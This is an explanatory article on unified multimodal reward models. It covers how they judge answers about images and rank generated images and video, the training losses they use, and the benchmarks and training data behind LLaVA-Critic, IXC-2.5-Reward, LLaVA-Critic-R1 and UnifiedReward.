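# Unified reward models for multimodal understanding and generation

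## What a multimodal reward model does

A reward model predicts which of several AI outputs people would prefer. Developers train it on records of human choices, then use its scores in place of human judgments, either to train another AI model or to pick the best of several outputs. A multimodal reward model does this for material that includes images, video or sound as well as text.

Most multimodal reward models judge only one kind of output, such as generated images, generated videos, or written answers about a picture. Since 2025, several research groups have trained unified reward models, which use one set of weights for more than one of these tasks. Much of the work on unified models tries to determine whether one such model can judge as well as several specialized models.

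### Two judgements

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, includes an example with a photograph of a traffic light. The question is how many directions a car waiting there could take once the light turns green. One answer gives three (straight on, left and right) and cites the arrow sign mounted between the signals. The other gives two. A reward model receives the photograph, the question and both answers, and should rate the first answer higher.

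Generated images require a different kind of judgement. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app where people type a caption, see two images made from it, and click the one they prefer or declare a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the person chooses again. A reward model for this task takes the caption and both images and predicts the person's choice.

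One caption in the *Human Preference Score v2* data (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a digital painting of a Star Wars character in a biomechanical suit, looking sad. Suppose one image is beautifully painted but the face is smiling, and another is clumsily painted but the face is sad. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that fit to the text and visual appeal can conflict, and people will weigh them differently. Unlike the traffic-light question, the choice between these images has no right answer, and at best there is a majority opinion.

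The traffic-light question is an understanding task, in which the reward model judges text about an image, video or sound. The painting is a generation task, in which it judges an image, video, sound or 3D object made from a prompt. One model can handle both because the input in each case is a mixture of text and pictures. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) presents UnifiedReward, a reward model for images and video. For understanding tasks, its input has a question and answers in place of the caption used for generation tasks, and the instruction changes to match.

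Both examples use pairwise ranking, where the model picks the better of two outputs. Pointwise scoring rates each output on its own, say 4 out of 5 for how well an image fits its caption. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, calls pointwise scoring the more widely used method. It also takes less computation on large batches, since ten outputs need only ten scores, while comparing every pair takes forty-five comparisons. Scores can also be used to rank outputs, but a ranking doesn't provide scores. In pairwise ranking, however, the model processes both outputs together, so it can compare them detail by detail.

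### Numbers or sentences

A discriminative reward model gives each response a single numerical score. Developers start with a backbone, a pretrained model that processes text and images. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small new layer, the reward head, and train the resulting model to output the score. This design is also called a "scalar", "regression-based" or "naive" reward model.

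A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and outputs its judgment as text. The text can be just "1" or "2", a sentence identifying the better image, or a judgment with reasons. Training usually begins with the same next-word loss that language models use; Wang and colleagues compute it only on the answer, not on the instruction or the image. Some hybrid models first write a critique, which a reward head then scores.

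In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared these designs on the same data, about 200,000 preference pairs for text answers. The discriminative model reached 64.5% on Multimodal RewardBench and 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, two test sets of answers about images. A generative model that outputs only "1" or "2" reached 69.3% and 73.1%, so each design did better on one test set. The largest gap was on questions about social bias, where the generative model scored 75.3% and the discriminative one 42.9%, worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge already present in the backbone, and suspect that a discriminative model would do as well if its training data covered such cases. They chose the discriminative design for their own model because it is simpler and takes less compute during reinforcement learning, although it outputs only a score and doesn't explain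 its judgments.

The generative design also benefits from training. Before training, the same "1 or 2" method scored 53.1% on VL-RewardBench, twenty points lower than after. Without that training, the model is a prompted judge, a general-purpose multimodal model asked to compare outputs.

### From choices to scores

Human choices take the form "A over B", but a discriminative model has to give A a number of its own. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give in *Direct Preference Optimization*, if output A has score a and output B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

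P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

Loss = −log σ(score of preferred output − score of rejected output)

If the model scores two outputs 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first output 73% of the time. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if they preferred the first output, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if they preferred the second. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69 either way. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore produce the largest corrections.

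The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee that an image with a score of 2.0 for one caption is better than an image with a score of 1.0 for another. The training data support only comparisons between outputs for the same prompt.

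The formula also treats every score as equally certain. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), an image scorer, outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single number, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two images' distributions. Uncertain scores move the prediction closer to 50%, which suits pairs on which the annotators might have disagreed.

### Two ways to train on preferences

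Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs. The pairs can come from people or from a reward model that ranks the outputs of the model being trained.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is high reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model (normally a frozen copy of the starting model). The best possible model for that goal multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward through probabilities: it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate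 reward model in it:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, w the preferred output, l the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the first logarithm to +2 and the second to −3. The difference in the brackets is then 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. This implies a 62% probability that w is preferred to l and a loss of 0.47, so the model can still learn from this pair.

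The standard formula has β inside σ, but Wang and colleagues print their formula for text answers with β outside σ, in front of the logarithm. With β there, the example would give σ(5), or 99%, and the pair would count as almost fully learned.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. They provide no ready probability for a finished image, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageReward*, so the diffusion version of DPO uses denoising error instead. Training lowers this error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one, both relative to the reference model.

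Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) works from scores and generates fresh outputs as it goes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training language models on mathematics. For each prompt the model in training produces a group of outputs, a reward model scores them, and each output receives an advantage:

Advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

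Suppose four images for one caption score 3.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.0. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first image more probable and the last less probable, while the middle two have no direct effect. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and a penalty keeps it near a reference model. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network.

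*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes each denoising step of a diffusion model as an action, with the reward given only at the end.

GRPO suits Bradley-Terry scores in that subtracting the group mean removes any arbitrary constant the reward model has added for the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable, because rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 then yield exactly the same advantages as the example above, even though their differences may be only noise in the reward model. *DRA-GRPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, mentions a later variant that omits the division.

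### The specialists that came first

The first widely used preference models for generated images were built on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists measures how well the image and text match. *Human Preference Score* (2023) trains CLIP further on human choices, then multiplies the cosine similarity of the two lists by 100 to get the score.

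CLIP needs the further training because it measures whether a picture matches its caption, but people also care about mangled hands and ugly colours. In tests by Kirstain and colleagues, plain CLIP predicted users' choices with 60.8% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Their scorer, PickScore, which is CLIP trained further on about 584,000 user choices, reached 70.5%. Human judges reached 68.0%, though they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the person who typed the caption had in mind. When PickScore and plain CLIP disagreed, PickScore often chose the prettier image, which sometimes matched the caption less closely.

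HPSv2, from Wu and colleagues, is another CLIP scorer, built using a dataset of 798,090 human choices. Earlier datasets contained mostly images from Stable Diffusion and related models, so it was unclear whether a scorer trained on them would work on other generators. Wu and colleagues trained on real photographs and images from four generators, then tested on nine generators, five of them new to the scorer. They also had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts because they were full of style words. For example, 28.5% of the prompts in their main source contained "artstation", an art website.

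ImageReward is often listed with CLIP-based reward models, but its backbone is BLIP, which lets the text and image features interact before a small network computes the score. Xu and colleagues trained BLIP and CLIP versions on the same rankings, which covered 8,878 prompts and 136,892 pairs, and the BLIP version scored higher (65.1% to 63.0%). In HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used a full vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, as the backbone because they considered CLIP and BLIP features too limited.

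Replacing the CLIP backbone with a vision-language model improved image scoring and also widened the range of inputs a reward model can take. A CLIP scorer is designed to compare one caption with one image, whereas a vision-language model can also take an instruction, a question and two competing answers.

Video scorers followed in 2024 and early 2025. VideoScore was trained on human ratings of 37,600 generated videos, covering several aspects of quality. LiFT's critic was trained on about 20,000 annotations, each with a score and a written reason, and VideoReward on 182,000 human-labelled examples from twelve video generators. VisionReward covered both images and videos, but with a separate model for each. LLaVA-Critic evaluated text answers about images and could both rank pairs and score single answers.

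### The case for one model

Wang and colleagues list eight of these earlier models. Seven score only generated images or videos, and LLaVA-Critic scores only text answers. The first argument for a unified model is that it would avoid much duplicated work. With separate models, a developer who wants to improve both an image generator and a chatbot that answers questions about photographs needs two training runs and two scoring conventions. A unified model would not remove the work of collecting human judgements, which is probably greater. UnifiedReward's roughly 236,000 training examples come from datasets that others had built for single tasks.

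The second argument is that training on one judging task may improve performance on another, an effect called transfer. Wang and colleagues present this as an intuition to test. They suggest that a model which understands images better should also be better at checking whether a generated image contains what the caption asked for, and that practice on still images should help with video, because a video is a series of frames.

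The hypothesis that learning one task helps a model with another is more convincing for some parts of a judgement than for others. Counting the arrows on a road sign and counting the apples in a generated still life are nearly the same skill. But it isn't obvious how learning to count arrows would help a model predict which of two paintings people will like. Jerky motion in a video may not show in any single frame, so learning to judge images may not help a model detect it. Testing the hypothesis also takes care, because a model trained on four tasks has usually seen more data than a model trained on one, and the extra data alone could explain the improvement.

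### How researchers test reward models

The standard test uses pairs of outputs for which the better one is already known. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it picks the better output. Yasunaga and colleagues shuffle the order of the two answers, so a reward model that always picks the first would score about 50%, the same as guessing. For their knowledge and mathematics questions, they took a right and a wrong answer from the same model so that writing style would not reveal which was right. Experts then removed about 40% of the remaining examples because the "right" answer relied on faulty reasoning.

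Five test sets recur in work on unified models, and Wang and colleagues use all of them except Multimodal RewardBench:

- VL-RewardBench has 1,250 examples of text answers about images, covering general questions, hallucination (describing things that are not in the picture) and reasoning.
- Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs of text answers about images, in six areas: correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering.
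- GenAI-Bench has human preferences between generated images, between edited images and between generated videos.
- VideoGen-RewardBench has 26,500 pairs of generated videos, with labels for visual quality, motion, match to the text and overall quality.
- ShareGPTVideo is a training collection with 17,000 pairs of text answers about videos, of which Wang and colleagues set aside 1,000 for testing.

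ShareGPTVideo is the weakest evidence of the five. UnifiedReward was trained on the dataset's other 16,000 pairs, so the test pairs closely resemble its training data. The preferences also come from a language model instead of people.

A judge's accuracy depends on how ties are counted. Suppose people called 20 of 100 pairs a tie, and a judge that always picks a winner gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 75% if the ties are dropped, and 60% if they are kept and picking a winner on a tied pair counts as an error. Kirstain and colleagues award half a point when either the person or the model declares a tie but not both, which gives the same judge 70%. This rule is also why random guessing scored 56.8% and not 50%. Wang and colleagues report the first two kinds of accuracy, labeled "diff" (ties dropped) and "tau" (ties kept). A discriminative model almost never gives two outputs identical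 scores, so Kirstain and colleagues count a tie when the gap in predicted probability is below a threshold set on validation data.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when categories differ in size, because it counts every pair equally. Macro accuracy instead averages the accuracies of the categories. If a test has 900 hallucination pairs and 100 reasoning pairs, a judge that gets 80% of the hallucination pairs and 50% of the reasoning pairs right has an overall accuracy of 77% and a macro accuracy of 65%. Macro accuracy can still hide a serious failure in one category. On Multimodal RewardBench, a small Llama model prompted as a judge agreed with people on 66% of the general preference pairs but got only 21% of the bias pairs right. The bias pairs include questions such as whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, where the correct answer is that you can't tell from the picture.

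No judge can reach 100% accuracy where people disagree with one another. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of image pairs on average, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often. In Wu and colleagues' data, agreement ranged from about 62% to 93%, depending on which two generators made the images, and it was lowest where the generators were of similar quality. A benchmark with many closely matched images therefore lowers every judge's accuracy, so a judge that scores 70% on one benchmark can be as good as a judge that scores 80% on another.

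## LLaVA-Critic: judging text answers about images

LLaVA-Critic, released in October 2024, is a vision-language model that scores or ranks written answers to questions about images. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) present it as the first open-source multimodal model designed as a general evaluator. Before its release, researchers who wanted a written judgment of such answers often prompted a proprietary model such as OpenAI's GPT-4V or GPT-4o, which cost money and gave them little control over the judge.

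LLaVA-Critic does not judge generated images. Its input includes an image, but only as part of the question.

### The training data

LLaVA-Critic starts from LLaVA-OneVision, an open model that already answers questions about images. To turn it into a judge, Xiong, Wang and colleagues assembled 113,000 evaluation examples covering 46,000 images. About 73,000 of the examples are pointwise and about 40,000 are pairwise.

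The pairwise examples come from three existing preference collections, VLFeedback, RLHF and RLHF-V. According to *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), each example contains a natural image, a question, two answers from different vision-language models, and a label for the better answer or a tie. Some of the labels came from people and others from GPT models. Each example also has a long justification by GPT-4o, organised around five evaluation metrics. In the pointwise examples, GPT-4o supplied both the score and the reasons for it.

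The evaluation prompts vary in their criteria and scenarios so that the model would follow whatever scoring instructions a user writes. The project page for *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) links to the data, the training code and models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### Two examples and the training objective

The traffic-light question from the previous section can illustrate both formats. A pointwise example would contain the photograph, the question of how many directions the car could take, and the answer "two". The prompt would also give a scale from 1 to 10 and criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it uses what the picture shows. The target output would be a low score, say 3, with the explanation that the answer overlooks the arrow sign between the signals, which allows a third direction.

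A pairwise example would contain the same photograph and question, and both answers, "three" and "two". The prompt would list the criteria and ask for the better answer or a tie. The target output would choose the first answer and explain that it reads the arrow sign correctly, while the second misses it.

Training uses the ordinary next-word loss on the whole target, including the verdict and the reasons:

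Loss = −Σ log P(next word of the target | image, prompt, earlier words of the target)

This loss gives the verdict no special weight. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct score and 0.8 to each of the 100 words in the justification. The score then contributes 0.69 to the loss and the justification about 22.3, so the score accounts for 3% of the total. Much of the training therefore teaches the model to write like GPT-4o, which may or may not improve its judgments.

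### How well it judges

Xiong, Wang and colleagues compared LLaVA-Critic's scores with GPT-4o's on several multimodal benchmarks, and its preferences with people's. They report that it matches or outperforms GPT models on multiple benchmarks and judges more accurately than LLaVA-OneVision without critic training.

The LLaVA-Critic paper checks how well its judge agrees with GPT-4o on single answers and on whole models. Agreement on whole models is easier to reach because errors partly cancel in an average. If GPT-4o gives three chatbots average scores of 80, 70 and 60, and LLaVA-Critic gives them 74, 69 and 52, the two judges rank the chatbots identically, though they may disagree about many individual answers. A developer choosing between chatbots can rely on the ranking, but training needs agreement on single answers because the model learns from each score separately.

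A later benchmark gives reason to doubt the project page's claim that LLaVA-Critic closely follows the evaluation prompt. For *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked nine computer science PhD students to compare pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or freedom from hallucination. One answer can be clearer while the other is more accurate, so a judge has to change its verdict when the criterion changes. The benchmark has 1,425 such judgments on 425 prompts. To make it difficult, the researchers discarded any pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

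On open-ended questions, the 7B LLaVA-Critic averaged 45.7% accuracy across the criteria, compared with 50.6% for LLaVA-OneVision without critic training. Accuracy on hallucination fell from 43.1% to 29.8%, while average accuracy on reasoning questions rose slightly, from 44.7% to 47.2%. These averages are all close to guessing, so the lack of a clear benefit matters more than the small differences. Xiong, Ge and colleagues found similar results for several other trained judges, which they attribute to training on overall verdicts with a narrow range of prompts.

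### What the model inherits from GPT-4o

LLaVA-Critic can at best equal its teacher, GPT-4o, when scored on agreement with GPT-4o, but it could surpass GPT-4o in agreement with people. When a teacher makes scattered mistakes, a student trained on many examples can learn the general pattern without them. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained text-only judges on GPT-4's verdicts, found that a student could outperform GPT-4 on two judging benchmarks.

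Systematic mistakes are harder to escape, because they are part of the pattern the student learns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one such mistake, a judge's preference for its own writing, in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained two copies of a 7B text model on the same pairs of answers, one with verdicts and reasons from GPT-4 and the other with those from the weaker GPT-3.5. On ordinary comparisons, the GPT-4 student was slightly more accurate (70.0% vs. 69.5% on one benchmark, 58.3% vs. 56.5% on another). But when GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a better one, the GPT-4 student chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the GPT-3.5 student.

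Part of this bias came from the written reasons. When Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which both teachers gave the same verdict, the gap shrank but remained, at 18.0% to 23.0%. GPT-4's reasons often listed depth and detail as strengths, and both are typical of its own answers. These judges were text-only, so the effect may differ in size for images. But LLaVA-Critic learned from GPT-4o's reasons as well as its scores, so it could acquire the same kind of bias even from examples that people labeled.

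### IXC-2.5-Reward: one number per answer

In January 2025, Zang, Dong and colleagues used the discriminative design for a similar job in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (IXC-2.5-Reward). They added a reward head to a 7B vision-language model. The head averages the model's internal features over all tokens of the prompt and answer and converts the result into one number. They trained only the language model and the reward head, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze the image encoder and the layer connecting it to the language model because these parts already link pictures to words.

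The model covers text, image and video understanding, and its training data include LLaVA-Critic's. For much of the new data, Zang and colleagues took existing questions with good answers and had the starting model write alternatives. For general questions and text-heavy images, GPT-4o judged which alternatives were worse than the original answers. For mathematics and instruction following, programs rather than GPT-4o checked the answers.

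Zang and colleagues also removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one, to keep the model from treating length as quality. A chatbot trained with the resulting scores wrote 274 tokens per answer on average, compared with 361 without this filter. The longer answers scored higher on all four chat benchmarks, but they kept the filter. They argue that the AI judges used by those benchmarks reward length even when the extra detail doesn't help the user.

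On VL-RewardBench, IXC-2.5-Reward had a macro accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o and 44.0% for an 8B version of LLaVA-Critic. IXC-2.5-Reward and GPT-4o tied in overall accuracy at 65.8%. Both IXC-2.5-Reward and LLaVA-Critic were trained at least partly on GPT-4o's verdicts, but only IXC-2.5-Reward matched or beat GPT-4o.

Most of IXC-2.5-Reward's lead over GPT-4o came from general questions, where it scored 84.7% to GPT-4o's 49.1%. Zang and colleagues explain that generative judges often declared ties on these questions, which a discriminative model almost never does. Some of the lead may therefore come from the test's demand for a winner. The two reward models also differ in backbone and data, so their results don't show which design is better. (Zang and colleagues print 54.6% for LLaVA-Critic on general questions, but its macro accuracy implies 34.6%, so the higher figure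 is probably a misprint.)

LLaVA-Critic can take criteria in its prompt and give reasons, while IXC-2.5-Reward takes less compute to run. Later unified models use both designs. UnifiedReward, for example, is generative and reuses LLaVA-Critic's data.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1: learning to judge by trial and error

In August 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues returned to the 40,000 pairwise examples and deleted GPT-4o's justifications and the five metrics. What remained was the image, the question, the two answers and the label. They wanted the model to work out its own way of comparing answers instead of imitating GPT-4o's. The resulting model, LLaVA-Critic-R1, writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and learns by GRPO from this reward:

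Reward = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0) + 0.1 × (1 if the output has the required format, otherwise 0)

Suppose the model judges one pair four times, always in the right format, and gets two verdicts right. The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct verdicts more likely. If all four verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The verdict now determines 90% of the reward, and the wording of the reasons doesn't directly affect it.

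Wang, Li and colleagues compared this method with LLaVA-Critic's original training, using Qwen-2.5-VL-7B as the backbone for both. The table gives their average scores. The judging column averages scores on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF, another test of paired answers, and the other columns show how well the model itself answers questions.

| Training | Judging | General image questions | Image reasoning | Video reasoning |
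|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 46.3 |
| None, but prompted to reason first | 62.0 | 57.4 | 43.2 | 49.3 |
| GRPO, format reward only | 62.6 | 57.4 | 43.9 | 49.5 |
| Next-word loss, 40,000 pairs with GPT's reasons | 62.0 | 56.0 | 42.9 | 48.4 |
| Next-word loss, all 113,000 examples | 62.5 | 56.8 | 44.1 | 49.4 |
| Next-word loss on 113,000, then GRPO on 40,000 pairs | 67.5 | 59.2 | 44.2 | 51.7 |
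| GRPO on 40,000 pairs (LLaVA-Critic-R1) | 68.1 | 60.7 | 45.8 | 53.2 |

LLaVA-Critic's original method improved judging by only about one point on this newer backbone and made the model worse at general image questions. GRPO on the same pairs improved judging by nearly seven points. Training first on GPT's justifications and then applying GRPO gave the best result only on MM-RLHF, where it scored 77.0 to LLaVA-Critic-R1's 74.7, so the justifications may still help a model that only has to judge.

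More surprisingly, LLaVA-Critic-R1 also became better at answering questions, although it was trained only to judge answers. Wang, Li and colleagues report that its average score rose from 54.3 to 57.4, a relative gain of 5.7%. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the score rose from 67.8 to 74.0.

Some of the gain comes from reasoning before answering. Rewarding the format alone produced about half of the improvement in image reasoning, and prompting alone produced nearly half of the improvement in video reasoning. But neither improved answers to general image questions, where full critic training added two points. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that looking for the hallucinated detail in one of two answers trains the model to examine pictures more carefully. Video reasoning also improved, even though the training pairs contained only still images.

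Training on questions lowered judging scores, even though critic training improved answers. ThinkLite-VL, a version of the same backbone trained to answer reasoning questions, scored 57.2 on judging, four points below the backbone itself. Critic training then raised its judging score to 64.9 and slightly improved its answers. When training on questions came after critic training, judging fell from 68.1 to 62.9. Answering improved alongside judging for about the first 200 steps of critic training, but peaked around step 350 and then declined.

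A model that can both answer and judge can choose among its own answers. LLaVA-Critic-R1 did this on MathVision, a harder mathematics test, by writing 128 answers to each question and comparing them in a knockout tournament, with ties settled at random. This raised accuracy from 30.6% to 44.1%, while choosing the most common answer gave 32.9%. At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 97.7% of the questions. The model therefore eliminated many correct answers when judging, though some of those were probably lucky guesses.

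Reinforcement learning did not solve the problem with separate criteria. On *Multi-Crit*'s reasoning questions, LLaVA-Critic-R1 averaged 53.2% across criteria, compared with 55.3% for its untrained backbone. When two criteria favoured different answers, it got both verdicts right 16.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the backbone. Its training prompt covered only which answer was better overall, so it was not trained to change its verdict to fit a criterion.

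## UnifiedReward: one model for images and video

UnifiedReward uses one set of weights to judge written answers about images and videos, as well as generated images and videos. Wang and colleagues released it in March 2025 and have since revised their paper. Like LLaVA-Critic, it starts from LLaVA-OneVision, writes its verdicts as text, and can both rank and score. It differs mainly in its training data and in the format that lets one model handle all four tasks.

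### Four tasks in one format

Every input contains an instruction, some text, and one or more images or videos. The table shows the pairwise version of each task.

| Task | Visual input | Text input | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | One image | A question and two responses | "Response 1 is better than response 2" |
| Video understanding | One video | A question and two responses | "Response 1 is better than response 2" |
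| Image generation | Two images | A caption | "Image 1 is better than image 2" |
| Video generation | Two videos | A caption | "Video 1 is better than video 2" |

For pointwise scoring, the model receives a single response, image, or video, and the target answer contains a score. The instruction specifies the task and the criteria for judging.

The developers' model card on Hugging Face, *Unified-Reward-7B*, has an example that asks what a picture of a handwritten seven presents. The first response describes a sketch of a cross made from two straight lines, and the second identifies the number seven. The pairwise prompt includes both responses and asks which is better and why. The pointwise prompt includes only the second response and asks for a score out of 100.

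Wang and colleagues rewrote the labels of every pairwise dataset as "X is better than Y", so the model learns one way to state a preference for all four tasks. This format can't express a tie, although LLaVA-Critic's pairwise labels include ties.

### Where the 236,000 examples come from

UnifiedReward's training set combines eight existing sources.

| Task | Source | Pairs | Single scores | Who or what supplied the labels |
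|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | EvalMuse | 3,000 | 32,700 | People |
| Image generation | HPD | 25,600 | – | People |
| Image generation | Open-Image-Preferences | 7,400 | – | Not stated in the paper |
| Image understanding | LLaVA-Critic | 25,000 | 25,000 | People and GPT models for pairs, GPT-4o for scores |
| Video generation | VideoDPO | 10,000 | – | An automatic scoring system |
| Video generation | LiFT-HRA | – | 20,000 | People |
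| Video generation | VideoFeedback | – | 36,600 | People |
| Video understanding | ShareGPTVideo | 17,000 | 34,000 | A language model |
| Total | | 88,000 | 148,300 | |

Wang and colleagues call the collection a human preference dataset, but only about half of the examples (117,900) come from sources they describe as human-labeled. Models or automatic systems labeled at least 86,000. Neither understanding task has a source labeled entirely by people, so UnifiedReward may have inherited some of the biases of GPT-4o and other AI judges. Its video rankings may have the same problem, since all 10,000 video pairs came from OmniScore, VideoDPO's scoring system for visual quality and match to the text.

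### From votes and ratings to pairs and scores

EvalMuse has about 4,000 prompts, each with several images from different generators. At least three people rated each image from 1 to 5 and marked which elements of the prompt it contained. Suppose the prompt is "a red apple beside two green pears", and three people rate one image 4, 4 and 3. The pointwise target is the average, 3.67. If two of the three people find the pears in the image, the target also lists the pears as present. Two people are enough regardless of the number of annotators, so with five annotators a minority could decide that an element is present.

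For pairwise training, Wang and colleagues used only the images with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt. If four images average 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 1.7, the first and last form a pair. This makes the label more reliable, because a gap of 2.6 points is unlikely to come from one careless annotator. But the EvalMuse pairs provide no training in comparing images of similar quality, which developers often need a model to do when choosing among outputs of the same generator.

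HPD provides closer comparisons. It contains 700,000 human votes on pairs of images, and Wang and colleagues labeled the image with more votes as better. Despite the name, it appears to be separate from the HPSv2 data, since they cite a different vote collection, by Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen. If all the votes went to the 25,600 pairs used in training, each pair received about 27 on average. A 14–13 split would then produce the same target sentence as a 27–0 split. Training on the share of votes would have preserved the difference in margin.

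ShareGPTVideo supplies both ranking and scoring examples from the same pairs of answers. Each answer already has a score, so one pair yields one ranking example and two scoring examples. The dataset's 51,000 examples therefore come from only 17,000 pairs.

It is also unclear from the ShareGPTVideo counts whether the model was trained on answers used to test it. The 34,000 scores would cover both answers in every pair, including the 1,000 pairs that Wang and colleagues held out for testing. The figures may describe the dataset before the split. But if the scores for the test answers stayed in the training data, the model had already seen those answers with their scores, and its test accuracy would be too high.

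The other sources needed less work. Wang and colleagues used the Open-Image-Preferences and VideoDPO pairs and the two sets of human video ratings directly. They took 25,000 scores and 25,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic, which contains 73,000 scores and 40,000 pairs (they report these two totals in reverse). They also kept any written justifications so that the model could learn from what they call human reasoning, although GPT-4o wrote the ones in LLaVA-Critic.

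### Training on the answer only

Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward with the same next-word cross-entropy loss as LLaVA-Critic, computed only on the words of the answer. If the loss also covered the prompt, much of the training would go into reproducing instructions that are nearly identical across thousands of examples.

In a short pairwise answer such as "image 1 is better than image 2", only the first number depends on the judgment. The rest is easy to predict once the model has learned the pattern. If the model gives the correct first number a probability of 0.7 and the rest probabilities close to 1, the loss is about −log 0.7, or 0.36. A Bradley-Terry model that gave the preferred image a 70% chance would have the same loss.

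Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, a generative model can change its choice when the order of the outputs changes. A Bradley-Terry model scores each image separately, so if it gives A a 70% chance of beating B, it must give B a 30% chance of beating A. UnifiedReward processes both images together. It could give "image 1" a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.6 when B comes first, and so choose whichever image came first. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses for their test on VL-RewardBench, but shuffling doesn't remove such a preference. A user can detect it by running each comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation.

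Cross-entropy has a different weakness for scores, because it treats numbers as words. Suppose the correct score is 5 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.4 is on 4 or on 1, even though 4 is a much smaller mistake. The model can still learn from many examples that 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is.

Wang and colleagues describe judging as a skill added to the backbone's existing ability to understand images. They trained the model on eight H100 GPUs with a low learning rate, which rose gradually to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 30% of training. If their batch size of 2 is per GPU, each update used 256 examples and one pass through the data took about 920 updates.

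Wang and colleagues report that the finished model takes about 1 second to give only a verdict and about 3 seconds to add a short rationale, no longer than the backbone would take. If the judgments run one at a time, scoring ten images would take 10 seconds without rationales and 30 seconds with them. Comparing all 45 possible pairs would take 45 seconds without rationales and over two minutes with them. Their pipeline for training other models saves most of the comparison time by comparing only five pairs among ten outputs and then scoring each output.

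### Scores without a common scale

Wang and colleagues standardized the format of the pairwise answers but kept each source's format and scale for the pointwise answers, to expose the model to different rating styles. They adjusted the instructions to match, so the model learns which scale goes with which prompt.

A score therefore has meaning only under the prompt that produced it. The model card's prompt for written answers specifies a score out of 100. A script on GitFront, *unifiedreward_scorer.py*, prompts version 1.5 to rate a generated image from 1 to 5, based on its match to the caption and its overall quality. Converting between the two scales is not straightforward, because a 4 out of 5 is 80% of the maximum but only three-quarters of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Even with an agreed conversion, a 4 that people gave an image and an 80 that GPT-4o might have given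 an answer would not reflect the same standard.

This is also the best reason to keep the scales separate. Rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1 would have treated equal ratings from different sources as equivalent without evidence that they were. With separate scales, the model can learn that EvalMuse's annotators were strict, for example, without scoring video answers lower.

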